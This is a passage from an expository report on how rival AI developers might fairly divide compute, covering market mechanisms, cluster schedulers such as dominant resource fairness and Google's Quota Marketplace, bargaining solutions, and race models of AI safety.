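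*Proportional Response Dynamics in Gross Substitutes Markets* (Cheung, Cole and Tao, 2025) extends the method to preferences with diminishing returns, provided that a higher price for one resource never reduces demand for another. Fixed-proportion preferences do not meet this condition, because a developer who needs two units of inference for each unit of training will buy less training when inference becomes more expensive.

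When a pool's members contribute their own chips, each party's budget is instead whatever its chips earn. Brânzei, Devanur and Rabani (2019), in *Proportional Dynamics in Exchange Economies*, found that with linear preferences the shares in such a market still converge, but the bids and prices may cycle forever.

### Misreporting in a small market

All these results assume that the parties follow the rules and ignore their own effect on prices. This assumption is reasonable for one student among hundreds choosing courses but doubtful for one of three developers.

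In the running example, nobody can gain by lying. If A pretends to want some inference compute and moves tokens there, B buys the training compute that A gives up, the prices stay at 0.015, and A ends up with less of what it wants.

B's flexibility is what protects the market. Suppose instead that B has the same preferences as C, valuing training at 1 and inference at 3. A is then the only buyer of training compute. The table shows what happens when A reports different values while B and C remain honest:

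| A's reported values (training, inference) | Price of training | Price of inference | A's share | A's true utility | Utility of B and of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1 (true) | 0.0100 | 0.0200 | 100 training | 300 | 150 |
| 7, 20 | 0.0078 | 0.0222 | 100 training, 10 inference | 310 | 135 |
| 3, 10 | 0.0075 | 0.0225 | 44.4 inference | 44.4 | 133.3 |

A lowers the price of training by pretending to care mostly about inference. It still gets every unit of training and has some of its token left over for inference. A gains 10, while B and C lose 15 each. A can gain at most about 11 this way. If only A and C were in the market, A could go from 300 to about 333.

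The last row shows that if A exaggerates a little too much, the price of training falls enough that B and C are willing to buy it, and A receives only inference because of the values it reported. To gain safely from exaggerating, A has to know the others' preferences quite well. Leading AI developers probably know a fair amount about one another's plans, so this requirement is a weaker safeguard among them than it would be among strangers.

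In *Nash Equilibria in Fisher Market*, Adsul, Babu and colleagues (2010) studied what happens when all buyers misreport their values strategically. They found many stable outcomes with very different payoffs. In a market with two buyers, each buyer's best stable outcome is one in which it reports the other's true values as its own. They concluded that buyers are very unlikely to report honestly.

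Lying can do only limited damage in some of these markets. *The Incentive Ratio in Exchange Economies* (2016) reports that a buyer in a Fisher market with linear or fixed-proportion preferences can at most double its utility by lying. *Nash Social Welfare Approximation for Strategic Agents* (2016) reports that if all buyers act strategically and have linear preferences, the geometric mean of their utilities is at least half of what honest reports would produce. Developers may not find the first limit reassuring, because it still allows a rival to gain up to twice its honest utility.

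A strategyproof alternative exists, but in this example it withholds too much to justify using it for the sake of honest reporting. *The Incentive Guarantees Behind Nash Welfare in Divisible Resources Allocation* (2023) discusses the Partial Allocation mechanism of Richard Cole and colleagues. The mechanism computes the market division and then gives each party only a fraction of its share. The more a party's presence reduces the others' utility, the smaller its fraction. If B has the same preferences as C, A would keep 56% of its share, and B and C would each keep half of theirs. Their utilities would be 169, 75 and 75, whereas an equal division would give each of them 133.3.

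### Markets for whole clusters

When a resource can't be divided, a market with equal budgets may have no price at which supply matches demand. Babaioff, Nisan and Talgam-Cohen (2017), in *Competitive Equilibrium with Indivisible Goods and Generic Budgets*, point out that this can happen with just two parties and one item. Suppose two developers have one token each and both want the same cluster. At a price of one token or less, both will try to buy it, and at any higher price, neither can afford it.

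Divisible compute can have the same problem. The two developers who share 100 units but need 60 each will both ask for 60 if the price is low enough for them to afford that many. At any higher price, neither can buy a useful amount.

In 2011, the economist Eric Budish proposed making the budgets slightly unequal. If one developer has 1.01 tokens and the other has 1, only the first can buy the cluster at a price of 1.01. In the formal version in *Machine Learning-Powered Course Allocation* (2022), budgets lie between 1 and 1 + β for some small β, and each party gets its favourite affordable bundle. The market has to clear only approximately. The clearing error is the square root of the sum of the squared errors for each item, where an item's error is its excess demand or, if it has a positive price, its unsold quantity.

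The six clusters from the previous section show how much a small difference in budgets can matter. Both rows of prices below clear the market exactly:

| Budgets | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 | Cluster 3 | Cluster 4 | Cluster 5 | Cluster 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 1.02, B 1.01, C 1.00 | 1.02 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| A 1.01, B 1.02, C 1.00 | 1.02 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

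With the first set of budgets, A buys cluster 1, B buys 2 and 5, and C buys 3, 4 and 6, for values of 40, 34 and 36. With the second, A buys 3, 4 and 5, B buys cluster 1, and C buys 2 and 6, for values of 36, 44 and 36. Because a budget difference of one hundredth of a token determines who gets the best cluster, the parties would presumably want to draw lots for the larger budgets.

A developer who does not get cluster 1 can envy its owner only over that one item. More generally, if the richer developer's share contains an item that costs at least as much as the gap between the two budgets, the poorer developer could have afforded the rest of that share.

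Budish proved that an approximate equilibrium always exists, and business schools use the method to assign students to courses. Othman, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein (2013), in *The Complexity of Fairness through Equilibrium*, showed that finding one is, in the worst case, as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, for which nobody knows a fast general method. This difficulty matters little for a handful of developers, but the clearing error is a bigger problem. A popular course can usually take one extra student, but two developers cannot both have the whole cluster, and an agreed safety cap should not be exceeded.

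Maximising the product of utilities avoids both the error and the unequal budgets. For the six clusters, the second of the two market divisions has the highest possible product, 36 × 44 × 36 = 57,024, compared with 48,960 for the first. The survey *Fair Division of Indivisible Goods* (2022) explains that this rule, mentioned earlier, secures both efficiency and envy-freeness up to one item for goods with additive values.

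The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the product is as large as possible, yet A would still envy B after the removal of any single item from B's share. Pick the item in B's share with the lowest ratio of B's value to A's value, and give it to A. This item makes up no larger a fraction of the original share's value for B than for A. Because A's envy would survive the item's removal, A values B's original share more than its own new share, which includes the item. So B loses a smaller fraction of its utility than the item makes up of A's new utility. The product therefore rises, contradicting the assumption that it was already as large as possible.

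*Characterizing Maximum Nash Welfare* (2026) shows that, among rules that choose a division based only on the parties' utilities, maximizing the product of those utilities is the only one with this guarantee. This remains true even if the guarantee is weakened to allow envy over any fixed number of items.

*Envy-freeness up to any item with high Nash welfare* (2019) notes that even approximating the maximum product of utilities can be computationally hard when there are many items. With six clusters and three developers, there are only 729 possible assignments, so a laptop can check them all.

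### Tokens and money

The mathematics does not require equal budgets. Suppose A, B and C pay with real money and A has three times as much as each of the others, roughly the ratio of OpenAI's compute to SpaceXAI's. With budgets of 3, 1 and 1, A buys all the training compute for 3, and B and C each buy 50 units of inference for 1. Their utilities are 300, 50 and 150. This division is efficient, but B envies A and values its own share at only a quarter of the whole.

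If A's budget is three times B's, B could have bought a third of A's share at market prices, so B never values A's share at more than three times its own. B therefore has no complaint if A's claim really is three times as strong. In general, a Fisher market with unequal budgets is envy-free in the weighted sense, with the budgets as weights. If developers pay with money, their wealth sets the weights.

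Money carries information that tokens cannot. Tokens are worthless outside the market, so a developer spends all of them even in a year when it has little use for compute. *Large Market Games with Near Optimal Efficiency* (2015) observes the same thing in large organisations, where managers often have no use for unspent budget. A buyer with real money can keep it when compute costs more than it is worth to them, and leave the compute to others. But a high bid may reflect either a good use for the compute or a rich investor, and the price does not distinguish between the two.

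The two kinds of market are also hard to keep separate. If B can sell its token to A for cash, A's wealth again determines how much compute A gets. B is still better off than in the money market, because A has to pay B for the token instead of outbidding B. Tradable permits work this way.

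## Rules used in shared computing clusters

Companies and universities have long divided compute among their own teams, and their clusters are the closest working evidence of how AI developers might share it. A program called a scheduler decides whose jobs run on which machines. *Incentives in Dominant Resource Fair Allocation under Dynamic Demands* (Fikioris, Agarwal and Tardos, 2022) reports that when only one resource is scarce, most schedulers use max-min fairness. Each user is offered an equal share, and whatever some don't want is split equally among the others. If three users want 20, 30 and 80 chips and the cluster has 80, they get 20, 30 and 30. When several resources are scarce, the usual rule is dominant resource fairness.

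### Dominant resource fairness

Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues (2011), in *Dominant Resource Fairness*, proposed the rule of that name for jobs that need several resources in fixed proportions. In their standard example, two users share 9 processors and 18 GB of memory. Each of user 1's tasks needs 1 processor and 4 GB, and each of user 2's needs 3 processors and 1 GB.

Dominant resource fairness gives every user the same fraction of its dominant resource and makes that fraction as large as possible. A user's dominant resource is the one its tasks use the largest fraction of. If each of user 1's tasks takes 1/9 of the processors and 2/9 of the memory, user 1's dominant resource is memory. If each of user 2's tasks takes 1/3 of the processors and 1/18 of the memory, user 2's dominant resource is processors.

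If user 1 runs y tasks and user 2 runs z, giving each the same fraction of its dominant resource requires 2y/9 = z/3, or z = 2y/3. The tasks then need y + 3z = 3y processors. With 9 processors, y can be at most 3. Memory would allow y to reach 3.86, so the processors run out first. User 1 runs 3 tasks on 3 processors and 12 GB, and user 2 runs 2 tasks on 6 processors and 2 GB. Each has two-thirds of its dominant resource, and 4 GB stay idle.

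The rule has four properties, which Parkes, Procaccia and Shah (2015), in *Beyond Dominant Resource Fairness*, set out formally. Suppose every user needs some of every resource, and let x be the common fraction:

- *Pareto efficiency.* Some resource has run out, so nobody can run more tasks unless somebody else runs fewer.
- *Sharing incentive.* Everyone does at least as well as with 1/n of the machines, because giving each of n users 1/n of its dominant resource is always feasible.
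- *Envy-freeness.* No other user holds more than x of your dominant resource, so you could not run more tasks with their share.
- *Strategyproofness.* If a lie lowers x or leaves it unchanged, the liar gets no more of its dominant resource than before. If a lie raises x, the others take more of the resource that ran out, which leaves less of it for the liar.

In a market with equal budgets, a user can gain by lying about its needs. In the same example, the market would allocate all the processors and memory, and users 1 and 2 would run about 4.1 and 1.6 tasks. If user 2 falsely claimed to need 2 GB per task, it could run 1.8. Under dominant resource fairness, the same lie would still leave it with 2 tasks.

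Users cheat schedulers when they benefit from it. In the slides for their talk *Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF)*, Ghodsi and colleagues describe a search company that gave dedicated machines to users who could keep them busy. Some users ran empty loops to make the machines look busy.

These guarantees depend on users needing resources in fixed proportions and on tasks being divisible. If users can run only whole tasks, Parkes and colleagues show that no strategyproof rule can be both Pareto efficient and at least as good for everyone as an equal split. Leftover resources can also create envy. *Envy-Free Allocation of Indivisible Goods under Leontief Preferences* (2026) has an example in which three teams share 16 GPUs. Two GPUs and eight processor cores are left over, and no team can use them because the memory has run out, but giving them to the wrong team would still make another team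 envious.

Dominant resource fairness can also lead to low total output. With m types of resource, it achieves only about 1/m of the highest possible total in the worst case. Each user's output is measured here as the fraction of its dominant resource that it can use. Parkes and colleagues proved that any rule with at least one of three properties (a sharing incentive, envy-freeness or strategyproofness) has the same worst case.

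*The Price of Strategyproofness in Fair Multi-Resource Allocation for Cloud Computing* (Lou and Luo, 2026) uses a fairer comparison, the highest total among divisions that are envy-free and at least as good for everyone as an equal split. With two resources, Lou and Luo found a rule that keeps all four properties and comes close to this total. For five users, the best fair total is at most 20% higher than the rule's. But with three or more resources, any strategyproof rule with a sharing incentive can fall short by a factor of m, even if it uses lotteries.

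### Finish-time fairness

Schedulers built for short tasks can rebalance shares whenever a task ends, but training jobs are much longer. *THEMIS* (Mahajan, Singhvi and colleagues, 2019) found that the median training task on one large company's cluster ran for 3.75 hours, so a newcomer could wait a long time for its share. The location of the GPUs also matters, because some models train much faster on four GPUs in one machine than on four split across two machines.

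They therefore measured fairness by how long a job takes to finish. Their ratio, ρ, is the job's finishing time on the shared cluster divided by its finishing time alone on 1/N of the cluster, where N is the number of jobs. If ρ is 1 or less, the job finishes no later than it would have alone on that share. Suppose a job needs 10,000 GPU-seconds and shares 16 GPUs with three others. It would take 2,500 seconds alone on 4 GPUs. If it gets 2 GPUs on the shared cluster, it takes 5,000 seconds and ρ is 2, while with 8 GPUs it takes 1,250 seconds and ρ is 0.5.

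Themis, their scheduler, leased GPUs for fixed periods and auctioned them again when the leases ended:

1. Only the jobs with the worst ratios could bid.
2. Each reported the ratio it would reach with each possible set of GPUs.
3. The scheduler chose the division with the lowest product of ratios, then withheld part of each winner's share to discourage lying, as in the Partial Allocation mechanism of Cole and colleagues.
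4. Jobs outside the auction received the withheld GPUs at random.

A single auction does not guarantee a ratio of 1 or less, but a job that loses has to wait, which raises its ratio and strengthens its next bid. In tests on a company's past workload, Themis was at least 2.25 times fairer than the leading schedulers of the time. One operator told Mahajan and colleagues that, without firm rules, there were "always individuals who would ignore the rules and dominate the capacity." Another said frustrated groups bought their own hardware.

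### Clusters of mixed GPUs

Dominant resource fairness doesn't suit a cluster with several generations of GPU, because a job can run on either old or new ones and doesn't need them in a fixed proportion. Jobs also differ in how much they gain from faster hardware. Mo, Xu and Lau (2024), in *Optimal Resource Efficiency with Fairness in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters*, proved that no rule can be strategyproof and also achieve the highest total throughput that envy-freeness allows.

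Their example has two users, one slow GPU and one fast GPU. The fast GPU doubles user 1's speed and quadruples user 2's. Total throughput is highest when user 2 has as much of the fast GPU as possible, so user 1 gets only enough to prevent envy. User 1 takes the slow GPU and a quarter of the fast one, for a throughput of 1 + 2 × 0.25 = 1.5. User 1 would get the same throughput from user 2's three-quarters of the fast GPU. A market with equal budgets would produce the same division.

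Now suppose user 1 claims that the fast GPU triples its speed. Based on that claim, user 2's share would be worth 2.25 to user 1, and user 1's own share only 1.75. To remove this apparent envy, the scheduler has to raise user 1's part of the fast GPU to a third. User 1's true throughput rises to 1.67, and total throughput falls from 4.5 to 4.33.

The general proof follows the same steps. When the scheduler maximises total throughput, the user with the smallest speedup always gets just enough to avoid envy, and can get more by exaggerating that speedup. Users can exploit a sharing incentive in the same way, because exaggerating also raises the apparent value of an equal split. Equal division is both envy-free and strategyproof, so the conflict arises only when the scheduler also tries to maximise throughput.

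Mo and colleagues built a scheduler, OEF, with one mode for users who cooperate and another for users who might cheat. The table compares it with two earlier schedulers:

| Scheduler | Envy-free | Sharing incentive | Exaggerating never pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gavel | No | Yes | No |
| Gandiva-fair | No | Yes | No |
| OEF, cooperative mode | Yes | Yes | No |
| OEF, non-cooperative mode | No | No | Yes |

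The non-cooperative mode gives everyone the same throughput. In the example, user 1 gets the slow GPU and half of the fast one, and user 2 gets the other half, so both reach 2. User 2 would have reached 2.5 with an equal split. The mode also protects only against users who overstate their speedup. If user 2 claimed a speedup of 3 instead of 4, it would get 60% of the fast GPU and reach 2.4. A user could probably understate its speedup by slowing down the test run that OEF uses to measure speed.

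### Credits for lending

Max-min fairness and dominant resource fairness both ignore past allocations, which is a problem when demand changes over time. *Credit Fairness* (Zahedi and Freeman, 2026) gives an example with three owners who each contribute one machine for three rounds. Owners 1 and 2 want two machines in every round. Owner 3 wants none until the last round, when it wants six. If the scheduler applies max-min fairness to each round separately, owners 1 and 2 get 4 machine-rounds each and owner 3 gets only 1, although it lent its machine in the first two rounds.

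Zahedi and Freeman's remedy is to give owners credits for lending and first claim later on their machines' worth of compute. Owner 3 would get all three machines in the last round, and everyone would finish with a total of 3. But they proved that no rule that treats owners alike can be credit fair, Pareto efficient and strategyproof. Under their own rule, LendRecoup, owners can't gain in the current round by lying, but they could still gain in later rounds.

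### Google's Quota Marketplace

Such a ledger records how much compute teams used but not how badly they needed it. Suppose two teams share two chips for two rounds. Team 1 needs the chips urgently in the first round and team 2 in the second, but both can use them in either round. A scheduler that relies only on their requests gives each team one chip per round. Each team would prefer both chips in its urgent round and none in the other.

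Sivan, Paes Leme and colleagues (2026), in *Quota Marketplace*, describe a market that Google built to solve this problem. It divides several hundred thousand AI chips, a double-digit percentage of the company's AI hardware, among teams that train models. Each business unit used to have a fixed pool of chips, and planners assigned them to teams every quarter or half-year. In the new system:

1. Central administrators give each business unit a weight, which is its total purchasing power.
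2. The unit's own administrators give its teams an income in credits. If a unit with weight W issues C credits an hour, each credit is worth W/C in the common currency, so issuing more only causes inflation.
3. Teams put their jobs in order of priority and can set a maximum price. Software turns this into a bid for each type of chip.
4. About once a minute, the market sets a price for each type. At price p, a team that bids b credits and needs d chips gets b/p or d, whichever is smaller.

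Suppose three teams bid 60, 30 and 30 credits for 100 chips, and the last team needs only 10 chips. At a price of 1 credit per chip, they get 60, 30 and 10 chips, which uses all 100. Google charges teams only for the chips their jobs occupy.

Sivan and colleagues compared two pools of similar size with the same type of chip. On average, 93% of the chips in the market pool were busy, compared with 75% in a conventional pool. Work that the company had chosen to prioritise occupied about 87% of the market pool and 42% of the conventional one. Because these were existing pools rather than an experiment, part of the gap may come from differences in their work. But prices clearly influenced the teams. When new chips arrived at low prices, teams moved to them without any announcement from management.

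The paper's two main theorems concern a simplified market with one type of chip, where each team starts with a budget of credits proportional to its weight. The first theorem is that the outcome is Pareto efficient if no team is large enough to move prices, teams always want at least as many chips as there are, and they can predict their own needs and future prices. The proof is nearly the same as for markets with equal budgets.

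The second theorem concerns fairness, meaning how closely each team's share of chips matches its weight, which Google's management chooses. If no team pays more than f times the average price, every team gets at least 1/f of the chips its weight entitles it to. For example, a team that pays 25% more than average gets at least 80% of its entitlement, because a budget that would buy 100 chips at the average price buys 80 at the higher price. Sivan and colleagues observed that prices vary a lot over time, but the long-run averages that teams pay vary less.

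Users can cheat in clusters that price compute in credits. A team could submit a job too large ever to start, which would raise the price for everyone else at no cost to itself. A business unit that issues 100 credits an hour could save 1,000 and then cut the rate to 10, which would make its savings worth ten times as much. Google relies partly on a policy that forbids teams to disrupt one another on purpose.

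### Hierarchies and conversion

Some business units own chips that only their teams may use, and some jobs can run on several types of chip. *Resource Allocation and Conversion along the Org Chart* (Deng, Fikioris and colleagues, 2026) describes how a market should handle both situations.

Each unit collects its teams' credits, spends them all on chips from the common pool and adds its own chips. Suppose the pool has 10 chips. Team 1 has 2 credits and buys from the pool directly. Teams 2 and 3, with 2 credits and 1 credit, belong to a unit that owns 6 chips. The teams' 5 credits buy all 10 chips in the pool, so the pool price is 0.5 credits per chip. Team 1 gets 4 chips, and the unit gets 6 for its 3 credits. With its own 6 chips, the unit has 12, which it divides between its teams at 0.25 credits per chip. Team 2 gets 8 and team 3 gets 4. If all 16 chips were in the common pool, teams 1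 and 2 would each get 6.4.

For jobs that can use several types of chip, the market can convert one type into another. Suppose there are 10 chips each of types A and B, and buyers bid 10 credits for A, 30 for B and 10 for either. The flexible buyers choose A because it is cheaper, which raises its price from 1 credit per chip to 2, while B stays at 3. Those who bid only for A get 5 chips in total, the flexible buyers get the other 5, and those who bid only for B get all 10 B chips. Conversion takes place only when the two prices are equal, so nobody can profit by buying one type and reselling it as another.

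Deng and colleagues proved that prices meeting these conditions always exist and that they all lead to the same division. The proof assumes that when a price rises, teams buy no more and spend no less. Their algorithm starts by overestimating each team's spending, then repeatedly calculates prices and lowers the estimates to what teams would pay at those prices.

### What rival developers would lack

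All of these systems except Zahedi and Freeman's assume a single owner or operator with authority over the machines. The owner sets the total by buying machines, can see who uses them, and can punish abuse. The table lists what each result needs:

| Result | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Dominant resource fairness is strategyproof | Users who care only about their own tasks, and a scheduler that enforces the shares |
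| Themis limits delays | Power to take GPUs back when a lease ends |
| OEF maximises throughput | Reliable measurement of each job's speed on each type of GPU |
| Quota Marketplace is efficient and follows the weights | Weights that everyone accepts, records of use, sanctions for sabotage, and teams too small to move prices |
| The hierarchical market has a single outcome | Separate budgets for each type of chip, and units that keep no credits for themselves |
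| Credit fairness makes sharing better than going it alone | A trusted ledger, and borrowers who stay to repay |

Competing AI developers would have the most trouble replacing the weights, which set how much each participant counts. Sivan and colleagues write that everyone at Google agrees on maximising value to the company, and that managers can settle disagreements about what is valuable. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have no common manager to set their weights. With only a few developers, each would also be large enough to affect prices, so the efficiency theorem would not apply.

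Rivalry also weakens strategyproofness, which guarantees only that lying will not help the liar's own work. If user 2 in the example with 9 processors claimed to need 6 GB per task, both users would complete a quarter fewer tasks. A team that wants to finish its work would never do this, but a developer might if it gained more from a rival's loss than it lost itself.

Research computing in Britain may be a closer comparison. According to *FAIR-Compute* (2026), the country is joining independently run supercomputers into a national system in which users act strategically and keep relevant information to themselves. But that system will still have central coordination.

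Zahedi and Freeman's pool needs the least from an owner, because each party's claim comes from the machines it contributes. But it depends on borrowers repaying. In their example, owners 1 and 2 have each borrowed one machine-round by the end of the second round. If they stay, they get nothing in the last round and finish with 3, whereas they would finish with 4 if they left and took their own machines.

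## Bargaining and the power to walk away

If nobody can make borrowers stay and return what they borrowed, a division of compute lasts only as long as every party prefers it to walking away. Bargaining theory therefore starts from the fallback point, what each party gets without an agreement. It then predicts how the parties will divide the gains from agreement, or prescribes how they should.

### Nash's solution

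The mathematician John Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, reduced a negotiation to the fallback point and the combinations of utility that the parties could reach together. Each party can veto any agreement, and the parties may agree to draw lots. Nash proposed four axioms, or conditions that the outcome should meet:

- *Efficiency.* No other possible agreement would be better for everyone.
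- *Symmetry.* Parties in interchangeable positions gain equally.
- *Scale invariance.* Measuring a party's utility in different units does not change the agreement.
- *Independence.* If some agreements become impossible but the chosen one does not, the parties still choose it.

Only one rule meets all four. With uᵢ for party i's utility under the agreement and dᵢ for its utility at the fallback point, the parties

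maximise (u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂) × … × (uₙ − dₙ).

If A, B and C would all get zero without an agreement, the Nash solution matches the outcome of the market with equal budgets: 200 for A, 66.7 for B and 200 for C.

Nash's proof was for two parties, but the same steps work for these three. Suppose first that A and C each value both kinds of compute at 3. If we measure A's and C's utilities in units of 200 and B's in units of 66.7, the developers can reach any three utilities that add up to 3 or less, so their positions are interchangeable. Efficiency and symmetry then give each developer 1 unit, which scale invariance converts back to 200 for A, 66.7 for B and 200 for C. In the real example, A values inference at only 1, and C values training at only 1. This rules out some agreements but not the chosen one, so by independence the answer stays the same.

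*Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem* (Roth, 1977) shows that Nash's efficiency axiom can be replaced with the condition that the agreement benefits each party, so his solution doesn't require anyone to value efficiency for its own sake.

Drawing lots helps when compute loses its value if split. Two developers who share 100 units but need 60 each might find no workable market price. Under Nash's solution, they would toss a coin for the 60 units, and each would have an even chance of building a competitive model.

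### The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution

Independence is the most controversial of the four axioms. In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) derived a different solution for two parties. As Kıbrıs (2008) explains in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, they kept the other three axioms and replaced independence with individual monotonicity. This axiom requires that a party not end up worse off when new agreements become possible and the best outcome open to each of the other parties stays the same.

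Nash's solution can violate this condition. Suppose two developers could each get as much as 100 by taking everything, and their best compromise gives them 75 each. A new technique then lets the first get 100 while the second gets 70. The product rises from 5,625 to 7,000, so Nash's solution moves to the new agreement. The second developer loses 5 even though nobody has lost an option.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives every party the same fraction of its greatest possible gain. The two developers could get an average of 76.9 each by drawing lots between the new agreement and one that gives everything to the second developer.

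For A, B and C, with a fallback of zero, the greatest possible gains are 400, 200 and 400. If each gets a fraction k, then A needs 400k/3 units of training, C needs 400k/3 units of inference and B needs 200k units of either kind. These add up to the available 200 units when k is 3/7. The table also shows what happens if the fallback is an equal division:

| Solution | Fallback | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
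| Nash | Zero | 200 | 66.7 | 200 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Zero | 171.4 | 85.7 | 171.4 |
| Nash | Equal division | 177.8 | 81.5 | 177.8 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Equal division | 177.8 | 81.5 | 177.8 |

B does better in the second row because A and C have little use for their second kind of compute. If A and C valued both kinds at 3, their greatest possible gains would be 600 and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would be the same as Nash's. Nash's solution is the same in both cases, because they differ only in agreements that nobody would choose.

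With more than two parties, equal fractions can leave some compute unused. Imai (1983) solved this in *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution* by raising the smallest fraction as far as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. This changes nothing here because equal fractions already use all 200 units.

The developers would also bargain over which solution to use. B would argue for the Kalai–Smorodinsky axioms, and A and C for Nash's. Nalebuff (2019) observes that when two principles of fairness lead to different outcomes, each side picks the one that favours it. He faced this problem himself when negotiating over $5 million of savings with a company 2,000 times the size of his own.

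Kıbrıs describes a game that the economist Eric van Damme proposed for settling which bargaining rule to use. Two parties each name a rule. If the rules conflict, neither party may get more than its own rule would give it, and they apply both rules again to the agreements that remain. For a large class of rules, the only equilibrium is for both parties to name Nash's rule.

### Prior advantage

When the fallback is an equal division, B gains 14.8 because it has a veto, although it contributes nothing to the trade between A and C. If A and C could trade without B's consent, as in the first version of the example, B would have nothing to bargain with. A bargaining solution for three parties therefore depends on what two of them could do without the third, which a single fallback point leaves out.

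The fallback matters most when the parties want the same thing. Suppose three developers divide 100 units of one kind of compute, which they value linearly, and would have 50, 20 and 10 units without an agreement. Agreeing makes another 20 units available. Nash's solution splits those equally, so the developers get 56.7, 26.7 and 16.7, and the first stays 40 units ahead of the third. With equal fallbacks, each would get 33.3.

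This gives developers a reason to improve their fallbacks before talks begin. If the first developer raised its fallback from 50 to 53, its share would rise by 2 units and each of the others would lose 1. A developer that expects a cap might therefore buy more chips than it otherwise would.

### Offers without an arbitrator

Nash's axioms describe the result of a negotiation but not how the parties reach it. In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein modeled that process, and Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989) explain his model in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*. Two parties take turns making offers until one accepts. Neither can commit itself to a final offer, and delay leaves both worse off.

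Suppose two developers are dividing 100 units, each refusal delays agreement by a month, and a unit next month is worth 90% of a unit now. Let x be the number of units the developer making the offer can keep. A developer that refuses will make the next offer and keep x, which is worth 0.9x today. It will therefore accept 0.9x now, leaving the other developer with x = 100 − 0.9x, or about 52.6 units. The first developer offers 47.4 units, and the second accepts at once.

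As the time between offers gets shorter, the advantage of making the first offer fades, and two equally patient developers approach a 50–50 split, which is the Nash solution. If one developer discounts the future at 5% a month and the other at 10%, the more patient one gets two-thirds. A developer with steady revenue might be better able to wait than one that fears a rival's next model.

The result does not extend to three parties. Binmore and colleagues give an example by Avner Shaked in which three parties take turns making offers and any division can be an equilibrium, provided that a unit next round is worth at least half a unit now. If someone asks for more than the expected share, the new offer gives one of the others less than half. Everyone then expects that party to get everything soon, so that party refuses the offer. Excluding strategies that depend on what happened earlier restores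 a single, nearly equal division, but Binmore and colleagues consider this restriction hard to justify. Alternating offers therefore give a much weaker reason to expect Nash's solution when there are three developers.

In the two-party model, only some alternatives to a deal are fallbacks in Nash's sense. Talks can drag on forever, an outside event can end them, or a party can leave for another option. Only the first two belong in Nash's formula. The option to leave matters only if it is better than the deal that party would otherwise get.

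Suppose two equally patient developers would split 100 units equally, and one of them could rent 40 units elsewhere. The split stays equal, because that developer has no reason to leave a deal worth 50 for one worth 40, so its rival can ignore the threat. A formula that treats the 40 as its fallback and divides the remaining 60 equally would instead give it 70. If it could rent 60 units elsewhere, its rival would have to give it 60, while the formula would give it 80. *An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) tested the two predictions in a laboratory, and the one based on credible threats performed well.

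The same reasoning changes the allocation in the example with fallbacks of 50, 20 and 10. If the developers could get these amounts only by leaving for good, the first would have to get 50, and the other two might split the rest equally. The third would then get 25 units instead of 16.7.

### A race as the fallback

AI developers would keep training models during negotiations, so without an agreement they would probably race each other. *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* shows that when parties keep playing a game against each other during a disagreement, a deal can be delayed even if they are fully rational and informed.

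Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race in which careful teams are slower:

1. Each of n teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1.
2. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins.
3. The winner succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.
4. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity.

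If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, cutting safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But each team already wins with probability 1/n, so the cut also costs it ε/n in extra risk. The two effects balance when s = μ/(en), or at full safety if that figure is above 1. With μ = 1, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these probabilities of disaster:

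| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Information about rivals' progress makes the race more dangerous because a team that knows it is behind, or that a rival is close, has more reason to cut safety. This complicates bargaining, since Nash assumed that the parties fully know each other's preferences. Developers who reveal their capabilities to negotiate could make the race more dangerous if the talks fail.

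A dangerous race also makes an agreement more valuable. With two teams, enmity of 1 and no information, each team's expected payoff is 0.25. An agreement to take full precautions would double that to 0.5. With five teams, the same agreement would raise each team's expected payoff fivefold, from 0.04 to 0.2.

These gains are equal only while nobody knows who is ahead. Suppose two teams know their capabilities, enmity is 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.3. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and its expected payoff is also 0.3. The other team gets nothing from the race and would still get nothing if the leader won safely, so the leader would have to offer it part of the prize to get its agreement. If they could divide the prize freely, Nash's solution would give the leader 0.65 and the other team 0.35.

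*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a form of prize-sharing to the model. Teams promise to give part of any enormous profits to good causes, and the promise takes effect only if everyone signs. Suppose two teams with enmity of 1 do not know their capabilities and regard a donation as 40% as bad as a disaster. By the paper's formulas, pledging 62.5% of the prize would lead both to choose full safety and raise each team's expected payoff from 0.25 to 0.56. Bova and colleagues found that firms gain most from joining when the race is most dangerous. They assume that the winner keeps its promise, but a firm that powerful might be able to break it.

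Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a bleaker conclusion about fear of disaster. Two players compete to deploy an AI system worth V, which is safe with probability π. Deployment costs I, and a failure costs both players D. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

- πV − (1 − π)D − I for the player that deploys first
- −(1 − π)D for the other

The leader and the follower face the same expected loss from disaster, so it doesn't affect a player's choice between leading and following. Suppose π is 0.8, I is 10 and D is 200. Leading is better than following whenever V is above 12.5, but deployment has a positive expected value only when V is above 62.5. Tan calls the range between these figures the "suicide region". If V is 50, the leader expects to lose 10 and the follower 40, so each would rather lead. Doubling D to 400 raises the top of the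 region to 112.5 without making either player more cautious.

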